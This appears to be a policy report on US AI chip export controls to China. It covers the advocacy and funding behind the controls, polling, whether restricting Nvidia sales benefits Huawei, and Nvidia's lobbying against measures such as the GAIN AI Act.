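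An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that chips that report their location could make smuggling negligible, and that even leaky controls make AI development much more expensive for China. The Chip Security Act would require such location checks. Treasury Secretary Bessent says the administration has already curtailed remote access (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) of the conservative American Enterprise Institute accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes.

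### Why party is a poor guide

The dispute is partly between Congress and the White House, because a president can trade chip licenses for something else, while legislators can mostly only object. By April 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) described a three-way standoff among Congress, the White House and the chip industry that had replaced the earlier bipartisan agreement. Republicans who favor strict controls also have to decide whether to oppose their own president.

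Reports about Megaspeed made that easier. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was developing a consensus on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). The same day, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) described a proposed amendment to the Senate defense bill that would ban exports of certain very powerful chips to countries of concern. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

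Views on chips also don't follow from views on trade. Someone can consistently want strict chip controls and more trade in soybeans or clothing, because those goods do little for China's military and the trade gives both countries a reason to avoid a conflict. Sullivan's "small yard" was based on this distinction. Someone who worries mostly about American factories and the trade deficit can also consistently want to limit Chinese imports but sell chips to China, because the sales bring in money. Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods as high as 145 percent in 2025 and then approved sales of the H200 chip to China.

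### Who pays the advocates?

Much of the research behind the controls came from think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife finance it. The most detailed account of these ties is a hostile Chinese commentary, *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (Sleepy, 2026). Sleepy says the foundation gave nearly $100 million to CSET, the Georgetown center where several of Biden's chip officials had worked, and more than $15 million to the think tank RAND in 2023. Sleepy also lists support for the Institute for Progress and for a CNAS report on building security features into chips.

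The commentary treats these groups as a faction with Anthropic at its center. Moskovitz invested early in the company. Tarun Chhabra, who helped design Biden's controls, now runs its national security policy, and the head of CNAS became a trustee of the trust that helps govern Anthropic. Anthropic also made two $20 million gifts to a nonprofit belonging to Public First, a political group. Public First's Republican arm later spent more than $260,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts, who had introduced a bill in December 2025 to freeze the existing chip limits for 30 months. Since the bill came first, the spending may have rewarded Ricketts's position but probably didn't cause it.

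Sleepy argues that Anthropic has plenty to gain from the controls, which hold back Chinese developers whose cheaper models compete with Claude. Amazon and Google, which own large stakes in Anthropic, also make chips that compete with Nvidia's. In 2025, Huang accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting to control the AI industry. Amodei called the accusation an outrageous lie. Anthropic says that national security matters more than any company's interests.

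Commercial interest can't explain where the idea of export controls came from. A CSET researcher recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in 2020, the year before Anthropic was founded. According to a book by the journalist Kevin Roose that Sleepy cites, Amodei and a co-founder wrote a memo urging limits on Nvidia exports to China in 2021, well before the company had a product to protect.

Concern about AI itself motivated some of the funders. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official then on Anthropic's board, proposed licensing large chip clusters and designing chips so they could be shut down remotely in an emergency. These measures go well beyond keeping chips from China. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, compared a remote shutdown switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's handbrake.

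Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is a better test of motive today. Both companies compete with the same Chinese developers, so rivalry should push them toward strict controls. OpenAI supported such controls in March 2025 but has since gone quiet, according to congressional aides and lobbyists cited in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026). One lobbyist attributed the silence to reluctance to challenge Trump. OpenAI also depends on Nvidia for chips and, since February 2026, for investment. Its own staff noticed the change, and a senior researcher asked in a company chat what OpenAI's policy on chip exports was, according to The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy*.

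Anthropic accepted a promise of up to $10 billion from Nvidia in November 2025, and two weeks later Chhabra asked senators to keep the H200 out of China. In September 2026 Anthropic left a trade group that wanted to soften the chip bills. So it isn't taking its position simply to please investors, although it benefits if the controls hold back Chinese competitors. The donors' money is also tied to the industry. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next large wave of AI safety grants depends on AI companies selling shares to the public.

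Chip companies do much of their own lobbying, so their interest is obvious. The three toolmakers also hired the consulting firm of Bruce Mehlman, a well-connected Washington lobbyist. It is harder to know which think tanks take chip companies' money, because federal law generally doesn't require nonprofits to name their donors publicly.

### What does the public want?

Polls from 2026 find majorities for restriction in both parties. The figures below are the percentages in favor.

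| Poll and proposal | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Compass, May: ban all AI chip sales to China | 58 | 50 | 55 | 67 |
| Chicago Council, spring: ban sales of sensitive high-tech products to China | 69 | 61 | 65 | 87 |
| AI Policy Institute, June: AI OVERWATCH Act | 66 | 63 | 61 | 72 |
| AI Policy Institute, June: MATCH Act, on allies' chipmaking equipment | 63 | 59 | 50 | 77 |
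| AI Policy Institute, June: Chip Security Act | 60 | 57 | 54 | 68 |

The figures for the three bills come from the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026). That group and American Compass both campaign on the subject, so the wording of their questions matters. American Compass gave respondents arguments for and against sales, then offered a compromise of selling chips a year or two behind the best. Only 9 percent wanted to sell the most advanced chips. Age made more difference than party, and 39 percent of Generation Z wanted a full ban, compared with 69 percent of baby boomers. *Toplines AIPI National Export Controls* (2026) shows that the AI Policy Institute told voters the MATCH Act would make allied companies follow American rules, but did not mention any cost.

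Many of the same people want more trade with China in other goods. *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026), from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, found 72 percent support for a deal to lower tariffs in return for Chinese purchases of American farm goods. American Compass classed 39 percent of its respondents as strong China hawks, meaning they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and at least some chip sales. Even in that group, 55 percent wanted Trump to seek more economic cooperation with Xi, while 24 percent wanted more separation.

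Opinion may also be weaker than these majorities suggest. In Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025), 44 percent of respondents chose the neutral option when asked about restricting China's access to critical technologies, while 40 percent approved and 17 percent disapproved. The poll was taken in April 2025, before most of the public fight over the H20 and H200.

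## Does denying Nvidia chips to China hand the market to Huawei?

The argument that should worry hawks most is that banning chip sales to China backfires, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly against this in the short run, since Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers. The argument is more plausible for the 2030s, but by then the outcome may depend more on the Chinese government than on the US government.

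### The argument and the reply

In April 2026, Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned that November, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Those who make this argument predict that Chinese companies, unable to get Nvidia's chips, will buy Huawei's Ascend chips, and that the sales will pay for better Ascends. They also expect Chinese programmers to switch from CUDA, the software used to program Nvidia's chips, to Huawei's software. Huawei would then have good chips and plenty of software for them, so it could compete with Nvidia around the world.

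David Sacks's objection to Biden's rules concerned that last prediction, because he thought China would have chips to export. This is a better argument for selling chips to Malaysia or the UAE than to China.

Hawks reply that factory capacity and memory supply, not demand, limit Huawei's output. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales add to China's total supply without reducing Huawei's sales. Hawks also argue that Beijing wants its own chip industry regardless of US policy, so selling Nvidia chips to China won't create lasting dependence on American technology.

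### How many chips can Huawei make?

Lutnick's figure of about 200,000 advanced Chinese chips for 2025 now looks far too low. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei alone produced 800,000. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that favors the controls, had used that number as a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate at the time. The hawks relied on forecasts of Huawei's output that have been too low.

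The official figure may have been more accurate for Chinese factories than for Huawei, because much of the 2025 output contained foreign parts. When engineers took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip that year, they found processors made by Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had bought about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024, and Chinese firms stockpiled over 10 million units of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it that December.

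Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. Its estimate depends on where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by earlier smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

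About a third of these chips use foreign memory, and the stockpile should run out before the end of the year. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative, but they account for a small part of the total.

Memory has replaced processors as the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity to end the processor shortage. CXMT, the memory maker that Biden's officials left off the Entity List in 2024, is expanding quickly, but from a very small base. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the chips it made in 2028 would have about as much total computing power as those it made in 2026.

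Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, blaming a tight supply of components (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). At its annual conference in September 2026, the company admitted that supply couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

### How good are the chips?

Analysts disagree about how Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950 does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. But ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that industry analysts consider the 950 roughly comparable to the newer H200 by some measures.

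The difference probably comes from how precisely the chips store numbers. AI chips run faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and the Ascend 950 can work with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 and H200 don't handle natively. The Ascend is about half as fast as the H100 when both use 8-bit numbers, but about as fast when it uses 4-bit numbers and the H100 uses 8-bit ones. This helps only developers whose models still work well at low precision. Tom's Hardware, a computer news site, places the 950PR between the H100 and H200 overall, but behind the H200 in both computing speed and memory speed.

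Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 processors, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, but uses nearly four times as much power. A larger version due in late 2026 will connect up to 8,192. Epoch AI considers linking chips the area where Huawei is most competitive, though Huawei hasn't published enough data for outsiders to judge how well its largest systems perform.

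Nvidia is also improving. Its best chip, a Blackwell, has about 7 times the raw speed of the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. But Washington doesn't allow Nvidia to sell the Blackwell to China, so the relevant comparison for a Chinese buyer in 2026 is with the H200.

### Comparing the approved chips with Huawei's output

The license records released in November 2026 make it possible to test whether American chips would replace Huawei's or add to them. By May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese companies.

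If each of these chips counts as one H100, the approvals are worth about 880,000 H100s. This slightly undervalues the American chips, because the H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100 but has more memory. Huawei's 1.5 million chips average about 0.59 of an H100 each, so they happen to be worth about 880,000 H100s too.

If Huawei doubled its output without changing its mix of chips, it would produce the equivalent of 1.76 million H100s, and the approved chips would be half as large a share of its output. Such growth is plausible, because Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips Huawei produced nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026. If every Ascend 950 were instead rated equal to an H200, Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s, and the approved chips would equal a little over 60 percent of that.

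What actually arrives in China matters more than either change.

| American chips reaching China | Number | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output | If Huawei's output doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything BIS approved | 880,000 | 100% | 50% |
| Chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 68% | 34% |
| Beijing's reported limit | Under 200,000 | Under 23% | Under 12% |
| Estimated sales, August–October 2026 | 96,000 | 11% | 5% |

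The last figure is the rough estimate from Nvidia's revenue that quarter, at $25,000 a chip.

These percentages would measure the gain to China only if no American chip replaced a Huawei one. If every approved chip arrived and each replaced an equal amount of Huawei computing power, Huawei would sell nothing, which is very hard to believe when it is raising prices by 60 percent. Some replacement is likely, since a buyer with enough H200s might cancel an Ascend order, but other Chinese companies would probably buy the canceled chips.

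### Did Huawei take Nvidia's customers?

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed from the 95 percent that Huang claims it had before the controls. ABC News reported in June that Bernstein estimated Nvidia's 2025 share at about 40 percent, roughly level with Huawei's, and predicted that in 2026 Nvidia would have 8 percent and Huawei 50 percent. In the autumn Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) notes that Huawei based this on its own data and acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to measure.

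Market share can fall while sales grow, and Nvidia's sales in China grew a great deal between 2022 and 2024. Huawei also hasn't gained everything Nvidia lost. In August 2025, the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon reported a 4,300 percent jump in revenue, just as Nvidia was reporting no H20 sales to China (Paoli (2025), *Nvidia’s China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump*). The percentage is that large mostly because Cambricon had been tiny, but the timing fits the argument that Chinese suppliers gain when Nvidia is absent. In June 2026, both Huawei and Cambricon were still expected to gain share (Deng (2026), *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*).

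Recent orders suggest Nvidia may not have lost the Chinese market. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. At list prices, the orders are worth more than $35 billion. Huawei expected about $12 billion from all its AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia may take more than a year to fill the orders, and Beijing may interfere, but China's largest internet companies evidently want Nvidia products even when they can get only the weaker ones.

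Competition with Huawei is strongest over these weaker chips. Gordon (2024) relayed a report that Chinese companies no longer considered Nvidia's reduced models much better than cheaper domestic ones. Silicon UK reported that weak sales that year forced Nvidia to price the H20 more than 10 percent below Huawei's Ascend 910B. Washington therefore faces a trade-off, because the weak Nvidia chips that do little for China's most advanced AI are also easy for Huawei to replace. Stronger chips are harder to replace because they give Chinese developers something they can't get at home, which is also the reason to restrict them.

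### Beijing's own restrictions

Beijing had already discouraged purchases of the H20, and by late February 2026 Nvidia still hadn't sold any H200s to China. Huang said in March that Nvidia had licenses and was restarting production. But Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Beijing had told Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips mainly in their overseas operations. American rules required the licensed chips to stay in China, so no buyer could satisfy both governments.

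In July The Information reported that Beijing would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy a limited number of Nvidia chips for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but wanted them to favor Chinese processors for running finished models. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

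That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's licensed sales to China that quarter. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of them as sales, or the sources may have exaggerated. A backlog of some size is more plausible, since the price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. Chinese companies plainly wanted more H200s than their government was letting in.

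On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data center sales out of its forecast. The halt is weaker evidence about Beijing than the backlog is. Kress gave no reason for it, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had resigned the week before, Washington was tightening its rules, and Nvidia announced a board committee on export controls and national security the same day. Any of these might have led Nvidia to decide that the sales were not worth continuing.

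Beijing's behavior supports each side on a different point. Officials who turn away chips that their own companies want must believe that imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers, as Huang says. But if Beijing can shut Nvidia out at any time, an American license can't preserve Nvidia's market there. Beijing makes an exception for training, so it seems willing to admit Nvidia chips where Chinese ones aren't good enough and to exclude them where they are. Under that policy, American sales help China most where it is weakest, and they are likely to stop once Huawei catches up.

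### Are Chinese developers leaving CUDA?

CUDA matters because programmers have spent years writing and tuning code for it, and moving that code to another company's chips takes time and often makes it slower. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out in 2018 and is still much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

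Running a finished model is easier than training one, and Huawei has made more progress there. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips to run its models at a data center in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce twice that many in 2026. But leading Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia chips.

Huawei is trying to make it easier for developers to switch from Nvidia's CUDA software to its own, CANN. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Huawei planned to publish CANN's source code by the end of 2025, and the company has since released many components. It has also offered outside developers access to tens of thousands of its chips. The Ascend 950 chip devotes some of its area to supporting CUDA's style of programming.

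Huang's argument is most convincing here. Nvidia's software improved partly because demanding customers kept finding faults in it, and a ban leads some of the world's best AI engineers to use Huawei's software and find its faults instead. Epoch AI, which is otherwise doubtful about Huawei's prospects, thinks this could improve Ascend chips faster than their specifications suggest. A chip shortage adds to the pressure, because developers have to get the most out of each chip.

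Selling H200s would slow this process only if Chinese developers then did less work on Ascend. Under Beijing's reported policy, they would train on the American chips but still have to run many of their models on Chinese ones. Huawei would lose little of the software work it gets now, though it might have to wait longer for help with training.

### Can Huawei sell abroad?

The evidence for the worldwide part of the argument is thin. Huawei leads a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology and has explored markets including Malaysia and Egypt. But in October 2026, HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) reported from the company's conference that Huawei was keeping its chips mainly for the home market and planned hardly any exports.

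That makes sense while supply is short, because each chip sold in Egypt leaves one fewer for Chinese companies. Beijing might still accept having fewer chips at home for the sake of a few prominent foreign projects. But Huawei can't yet supply foreign cloud companies on anything like Nvidia's scale, since its entire 2026 output has less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's.

More American chips in China could even help Huawei's exports. If H200s relieved the shortage in China, Huawei would have more Ascends to spare for other countries. Huang's argument assumes that Huawei has to win its home market before it can expand abroad. That may be true of its software and reputation, but for the next few years the number of chips matters more.

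### What would settle the question?

Answering this question requires knowing how Huawei would have developed if the United States had not limited Nvidia's sales but had kept all its other restrictions. Comparing today with a world without any controls would be misleading, because Huawei could then have kept buying processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and its chips would probably be much better. The restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory hold Huawei back, while the restrictions on Nvidia's chips give it customers. Critics of the controls often treat them as one policy, which makes it too easy to blame the chip ban for everything Huawei has achieved.

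It would help to know whether Huawei invests more when it sells more. The 60 percent price rise suggests one way the ban could strengthen the company, because a shortage raises its profits even when it can't make more chips. But Huawei expected almost $100 billion of revenue for 2023 from all its businesses, and it has government support. For now it seems to lack memory chips and modern chipmaking machines more than money. CXMT's spending plans might be better evidence, since memory makers have to predict demand years ahead.

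The most important unknown is what Beijing would have done if Washington had never restricted the chips. Its chip fund dates from 2014, so self-sufficiency was already the policy, but Beijing still had to persuade companies like Alibaba to accept worse chips. Eric Xu said in 2025 that export controls had forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. That account serves Huawei's interests, but the controls probably did make Chinese companies more willing to cooperate. Internal Chinese documents from before October 2022 might show how far officials meant to push these companies, but nobody outside has published any.

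Washington can't undo that lesson by offering chips again. A Chinese company that experienced the reversals in US policy on the H20 has good reason to keep Huawei as a supplier even if Nvidia's chips are better. Even if Huang is right that the controls created Huawei's opportunity, he could be wrong that lifting them would remove it.

Until about 2028, Huawei's output is likely to stay limited by its memory supply, and most American chips that reach China will add to the country's computing power. After that, the answer is less certain. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. Huawei would then need customers for those chips, and finding them would depend heavily on whether Chinese and foreign programmers had stayed with Nvidia's CUDA software.

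If the next two or three years of AI development will be decisive, the computing power that chip sales would add now should therefore matter more than the customers Huawei might gain later. Those customers are a bigger concern in a contest lasting decades, but anyone worried about losing them would also need to explain why Beijing would let Nvidia keep them.

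## How has Nvidia tried to change the controls, and what has it won?

Nvidia's warnings about Huawei have persuaded President Trump more often than they have persuaded Congress or Trump's security advisers. Since 2025 the company has regained permission to sell the H20 to China, gained permission to sell the H200, and seen Congress drop a bill that would have put American buyers first. It failed to prevent the H20 ban or to get Blackwell chips approved. Trade talks or officials' own opinions could explain part of nearly every success.

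### From two contracts to a lobbying operation

Nvidia lobbied very little before the controls. It returned to federal lobbying in December 2022, two months after the first broad chip rule, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics. Nvidia had spent about $600,000 by the end of 2023, and it spent $640,000 in 2024. In early 2024 it was paying two outside firms $80,000 each per quarter, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. At that rate, the two contracts would account for the full $640,000, so Nvidia apparently had almost no lobbying team of its own. One of the firms was probably the Nickles Group, which reported $320,000 from Nvidia across four filings, according to congress.wiki.

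In 2025 Nvidia spent nearly eight times as much as the year before. The table uses Issue One's figures.

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | Up 8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | Up 12% |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | Down 2% |
| ByteDance | $8.3 million | Down 20% |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | Up 673% |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | Up 70% |

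Amazon spent $17.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Most of these companies lobby on many more subjects than Nvidia does, including privacy and content moderation, so the table understates how much Nvidia spends on chip lobbying compared with the others. Still, Nvidia's $4.95 million is small for a company with so much at stake. The H20 restriction cost it $4.5 billion, about 900 times as much.

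Nvidia's quarterly lobbying spending in 2025 peaked at $1.9 million in July to September, three times as much as in the previous quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). At the time, H20 sales were returning and Congress was considering the bill on American buyers. Spending fell to $1.46 million in October to December, according to QuiverQuant.

Nvidia's lobbying spending no longer stands out among AI companies. It spent $1.25 million from April to June 2026, less than Anthropic alone, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $3.17 million, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) reported that all three set records from July to September, which would put Nvidia above $1.9 million. It put their combined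 total at nearly $6 million, while POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put it at about $7.5 million. The higher figure may double-count fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, since companies with their own lobbyists normally include those fees in their totals. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

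Nvidia also hired BGR and Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, two of Washington's best-known lobbying firms. BGR assigned five lobbyists to Nvidia, Legis1 reports. Brownstein's team includes Nadeam Elshami, a former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader, and Ed Royce, a Republican who once chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Nvidia's other lobbyists include Stewart Barber, who previously represented Intel on export controls, and Flynn Rico-Johnson, who worked for Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar (Legis1). Nvidia hired both firms months before the scandal of November 2026, although *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Builds Lobbying Army* (Scott, 2026) describes the contracts as a response to it.

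### What the filings leave out

Federal lobbying reports list a company's total spending and the bills it discussed, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each bill. Nvidia's report for the last quarter of 2025 lists the Chip Security Act, the annual defense bill and the export regulations, along with quantum computing and workforce policy, so it doesn't show whether most of the money went to lobbying on chips.

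The law also counts someone as a lobbyist only if lobbying is at least a fifth of their work for a client. A chief executive can therefore discuss export policy with the president without appearing in the reports as a lobbyist. The same is probably true of Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. He oversees the company's government affairs team from California, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026). In CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push*, unnamed sources say Teter spoke with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. If that is accurate, some of Nvidia's most valuable lobbying is missing from the filings.

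Trade associations are another gap. Teter is a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association and helped direct its lobbying, according to CBS News, which reports a campaign of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China. That figure shouldn't be taken for Nvidia's own spending. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) found $4.97 million reported by Nvidia's team for 2025 and couldn't trace $3.7 million of the CBS total in the filings.

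Some Nvidia shareholders have asked for fuller reports on the company's lobbying. In a proposal published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, they point out that Cisco, Intel, Qualcomm and Salesforce tell shareholders each year how much of their trade association payments goes to lobbying. NVIDIA's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) commits the company to filing the federal reports the law already requires.

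### Huang's access to the president

*The Trump-Jensen speakerphone diplomacy* (Chen, 2026) reports that Trump and Huang first disagreed over policy but ended up on the same side. In September 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for AI safety rules, Trump phoned Huang from the stage of a technology conference in Los Angeles and told the audience that robots would not take over the world. The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos had also courted Trump, but that experts thought Huang had unusual influence.

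This access matters more under Trump than it would have under Biden, because Trump decides the largest questions himself. Under Biden, a company that persuaded one official still had to overcome the others.

Warnings about Jensen Huang didn't end his relationship with Trump. Intelligence officials briefed Trump twice about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom they suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, according to a New York Times report summarized in *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings* (Barber, 2026). Trump took no action after the first briefing, in late 2025, and brought Jensen Huang with him to Beijing after the second. Beijing denies that Alice Huang was a spy.

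But access has limits, as Huang found in October 2025 when Trump's advisers united against Blackwell sales.

### Pledges, gifts and public arguments

Nvidia's promises to invest in the United States didn't prevent export restrictions on its H20 chip in April 2025. NPR reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had shelved restrictions on the chip after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, where seats cost $1 million, and promised new spending on American data centers. Within a week, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted the chip after all. That same week, the company announced plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States over four years with its manufacturing partners.

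The pledge may have helped Nvidia later, since it gave Trump a reason to treat the company's success as part of his administration's industrial policy. *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* (Spiering, 2026) argues that the president's economic vision increasingly rests on his relationship with Huang. It is hard to say how much Nvidia gave up in return, because it might have done much of what it pledged anyway. American demand for its equipment was enormous, and tariffs were already giving companies a reason to build in the United States.

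Nvidia also pledged $25 million toward the ballroom Trump is adding to the White House, about five times what it spent on lobbying in 2025. The gift isn't a lobbying expense, so it doesn't appear in the quarterly totals. Barber asks whether it affected how officials judged the risks of selling to China, but cites no evidence that it did. Nvidia has since set up a political action committee, which can collect money from employees and give it to candidates. When it announced the committee, the company told employees that Congress's decisions could have "substantial consequences for the AI industry," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*.

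Nvidia has often publicly attacked the controls and their supporters. In January 2025, it complained that Biden's officials had drafted the diffusion rule in secret. It was too late to change the rule, but Trump's officials would soon decide what to do with it. In May, after Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, an Nvidia spokesperson accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales." The accusation probably damaged Nvidia's credibility to some extent, because Huang told senators in December 2026 that people were smuggling its chips.

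### Designing around the limits

Nvidia's most profitable response to the controls was to design the A800, the H800 and later the H20 to fit the published limits. These chips kept its Chinese business growing while it spent only about $600,000 a year on lobbying.

Redesigning chips to fit the export limits has two weaknesses. BIS can restrict the new chip, as it did with all three of Nvidia's redesigns, and Nvidia may be left with inventory made for a single market. The redesigns also made officials suspicious, and by 2025 many in Washington saw a chip built for China as a loophole. Lobbying became more important as tighter limits made it harder to design a permitted chip that Chinese companies would still want.

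Nvidia has proposed a weaker product and asked permission to sell it. Trump said in 2025 that he was open to a weaker version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, but important cabinet members opposed it.

### The fight over the GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act in 2025. It would have required Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers to fill orders from American customers before exporting their most powerful AI chips to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also offered "trusted" buyers exemptions from some export licenses. Supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill.

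The requirement could have worked almost like a ban. If American companies had ordered every advanced chip Nvidia could make, none would have been left for China. Nvidia could have sold these chips to China only if it made more than American customers wanted and BIS issued licenses.

Nvidia said that the bill would restrict global competition and was unnecessary because the company would never deprive American customers. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because if Nvidia was already going to serve Americans first, the bill would have added little beyond paperwork. A better objection is that American companies could have placed large orders just to keep chips away from Chinese competitors.

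Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill. Both buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have gained priority over Chinese customers, as TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* explains. China hawks and AI safety groups also supported it, for different reasons.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, led a White House effort against the bill, joined by the White House office that deals with Congress. Four unnamed sources told Axios, for *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports*, that officials had phoned legislators, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, to ask them to oppose the bill. The calls took place before Thanksgiving, while House and Senate negotiators were still working on the defense bill. The White House and Banks didn't respond to Axios's requests for comment.

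Huang came to Washington on December 3, 2025, and told reporters outside Speaker Mike Johnson's office that he was there to "answer questions about AI." Just before one o'clock that afternoon, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that negotiators had left the bill out. Huang's visit probably came too late to affect the outcome, because the White House had been calling legislators for weeks and Republican leaders had little reason to fight their own president over one provision.

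The result is also a good reason not to explain chip policy by lobbying budgets. Microsoft and Amazon together spent about $28 million on lobbying in 2025, more than five times as much as Nvidia, and they lost. They were also lobbying on many other subjects, and neither needed the bill as much as Nvidia needed to stop it. Still, Nvidia's advantage here was support from the White House rather than money.

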